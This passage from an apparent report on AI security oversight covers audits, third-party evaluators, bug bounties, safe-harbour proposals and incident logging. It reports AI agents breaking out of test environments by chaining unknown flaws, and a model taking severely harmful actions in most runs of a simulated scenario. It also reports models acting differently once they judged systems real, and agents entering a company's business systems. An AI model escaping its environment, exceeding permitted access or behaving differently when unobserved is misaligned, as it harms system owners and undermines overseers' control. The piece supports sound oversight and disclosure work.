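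An auditor who examined only Anthropic's own systems would have missed the open connection, because it was in Irregular's environment. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its defences that spring, but it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". An audit of a developer should therefore also cover its contractors, including its assessors. This is awkward in such a small field, because the auditor might be checking a competitor.

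OpenAI's failure was harder to find by testing because the agents combined several previously unknown flaws, and an ordinary penetration test looks mainly for known ones. A tester using an equally capable model might have done better. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to have the model under test try to escape first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second closed environment.

Even without finding those flaws, an auditor could have asked which activities OpenAI didn't monitor and learned that they included its hacking tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may slightly overstate what monitoring would have achieved at the time, because OpenAI has improved it since July.

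Timing would have mattered for the other warnings. An annual audit on a random date would have had about a one in eight chance of falling in the six and a half weeks between the late-May observation and the break-in. Continuous access, such as METR now has at Anthropic, would have given an assessor a much better chance of seeing them.

AISI had deliberately allowed the internet access, so a check that its controls worked as intended would have found nothing wrong with it. A reviewer would have had to challenge the decision itself. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models, so a useful reviewer would have asked when it had last assessed that risk.

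More testing of the models with the existing tests might not have helped. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not warn it of such serious misbehaviour because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic could measure the problem once it knew of the scenario. In a simulated copy of the incident that it built afterwards, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

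### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

All the assessors described so far had some form of permission. In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026), the agents reached salary records and internal messages.

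Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said had exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

Both sides could be right about the rules. Researchers generally expect one another to avoid damage and report their findings privately, but a company's programme may be much stricter about which systems they may access and when they must stop. Cathedral had a commercial reason to make the intrusion sound dramatic, and Anthropic, which filed to go public that month, had a strong reason to make it sound minor.

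The intrusion is good evidence that a small outside team could quickly get into some of Anthropic's office systems, but weak evidence about how secure the model weights are. The agents did not reach the weights, but this would be reassuring only if they had seriously tried, and even then another team might succeed.

Cathedral chose its own target and method, and no contract gave Anthropic the right to approve the findings. An invited penetration tester would probably have reported the same weakness only to Anthropic.

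### Bounties, disclosure and the law

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws. It lists the systems they may test and the methods they may use, and usually pays more for serious flaws. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the company privately, allows time for a fix (often 90 days) and then publishes. In 2023, for example, researchers found that ChatGPT could reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details, if a user asked it to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI in August and published in November.

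Outside testing improves security only if the company acts on the findings. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times article, describes independent researchers who found flaws that let them view OpenAI employees' internal messages, internal code and ChatGPT users' conversations. The researchers said OpenAI at first ignored their reports. If so, OpenAI's system for receiving reports failed even though the testing had found real flaws.

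Researchers who test without permission also take a legal risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and lets victims sue. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from applying its own law. A company can also close a researcher's account for breaking its terms of use, which often forbid attempts to get around safeguards.

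### The safe-harbour proposals

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for such work. Universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants to keep companies from choosing only friendly researchers. Researchers who lost their accounts could appeal.

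A year later, many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, disclosure programmes that cover safety as well as security, and a centre that would pass reports to every affected company. The centre matters because a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards often works on another's, and an ordinary bounty lets the researcher tell only the company that pays.

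A criminal caught breaking in could claim to be a researcher, but the 2024 proposal handles this fairly well because anyone who steals data or breaks the disclosure rules would lose the protection. Large numbers of poor reports are harder to stop. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties in early 2026 after receiving too many worthless reports written with AI. A shared centre would attract such reports too, and its list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to thieves.

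A developer's promise also can't bind other companies. Cathedral got in through third-party software, so even a generous safe harbour from Anthropic might not have protected it from a lawsuit by the software's supplier. It is also unclear whether a researcher is still acting in good faith if they tell an AI agent to stay within the rules and it doesn't. After the summer's incidents, companies could reasonably require researchers to monitor their agents in real time.

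Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI widened its legal promise in 2024 to cover research into model vulnerabilities. Anthropic has offered bounties of up to $25,000 for ways around its safeguards against dangerous biological and chemical requests, though it chose who could take part. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research. Signatories of the EU's Code have accepted its ban on retaliation. There does not yet seem to be a central system for sharing flaw reports among all developers.

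### Failures that nobody sees

Security incidents can't show how many failures assessors prevented. Suppose assessors find and close 30 unintended internet connections in a year but miss five, and each of the five leads to a break-in. The assessors caught six out of seven problems, but the public hears only about the five failures. It would also hear about five if only five connections had existed and the assessors had missed them all.

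The number of known incidents also depends on whether developers search for them and disclose them. Anthropic found its first three cases within about a day of searching, and they might still be unknown if OpenAI had said nothing. Google knew in July about three cases of its own but disclosed them only in September, when The Wall Street Journal asked, according to Willison (2026). Google said they didn't warrant disclosure because its model had caused no harm and had stopped as soon as it determined that the systems were real. A developer may have no reported incidents because its controls are excellent or because it never searched its transcripts.

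METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation (The Decoder). The logs would be more informative if they also included problems fixed before any harm occurred, and recorded who found each one and how long it had existed. Researchers could then compare the number of problems caught by outside assessors, by employees and by automatic monitors.
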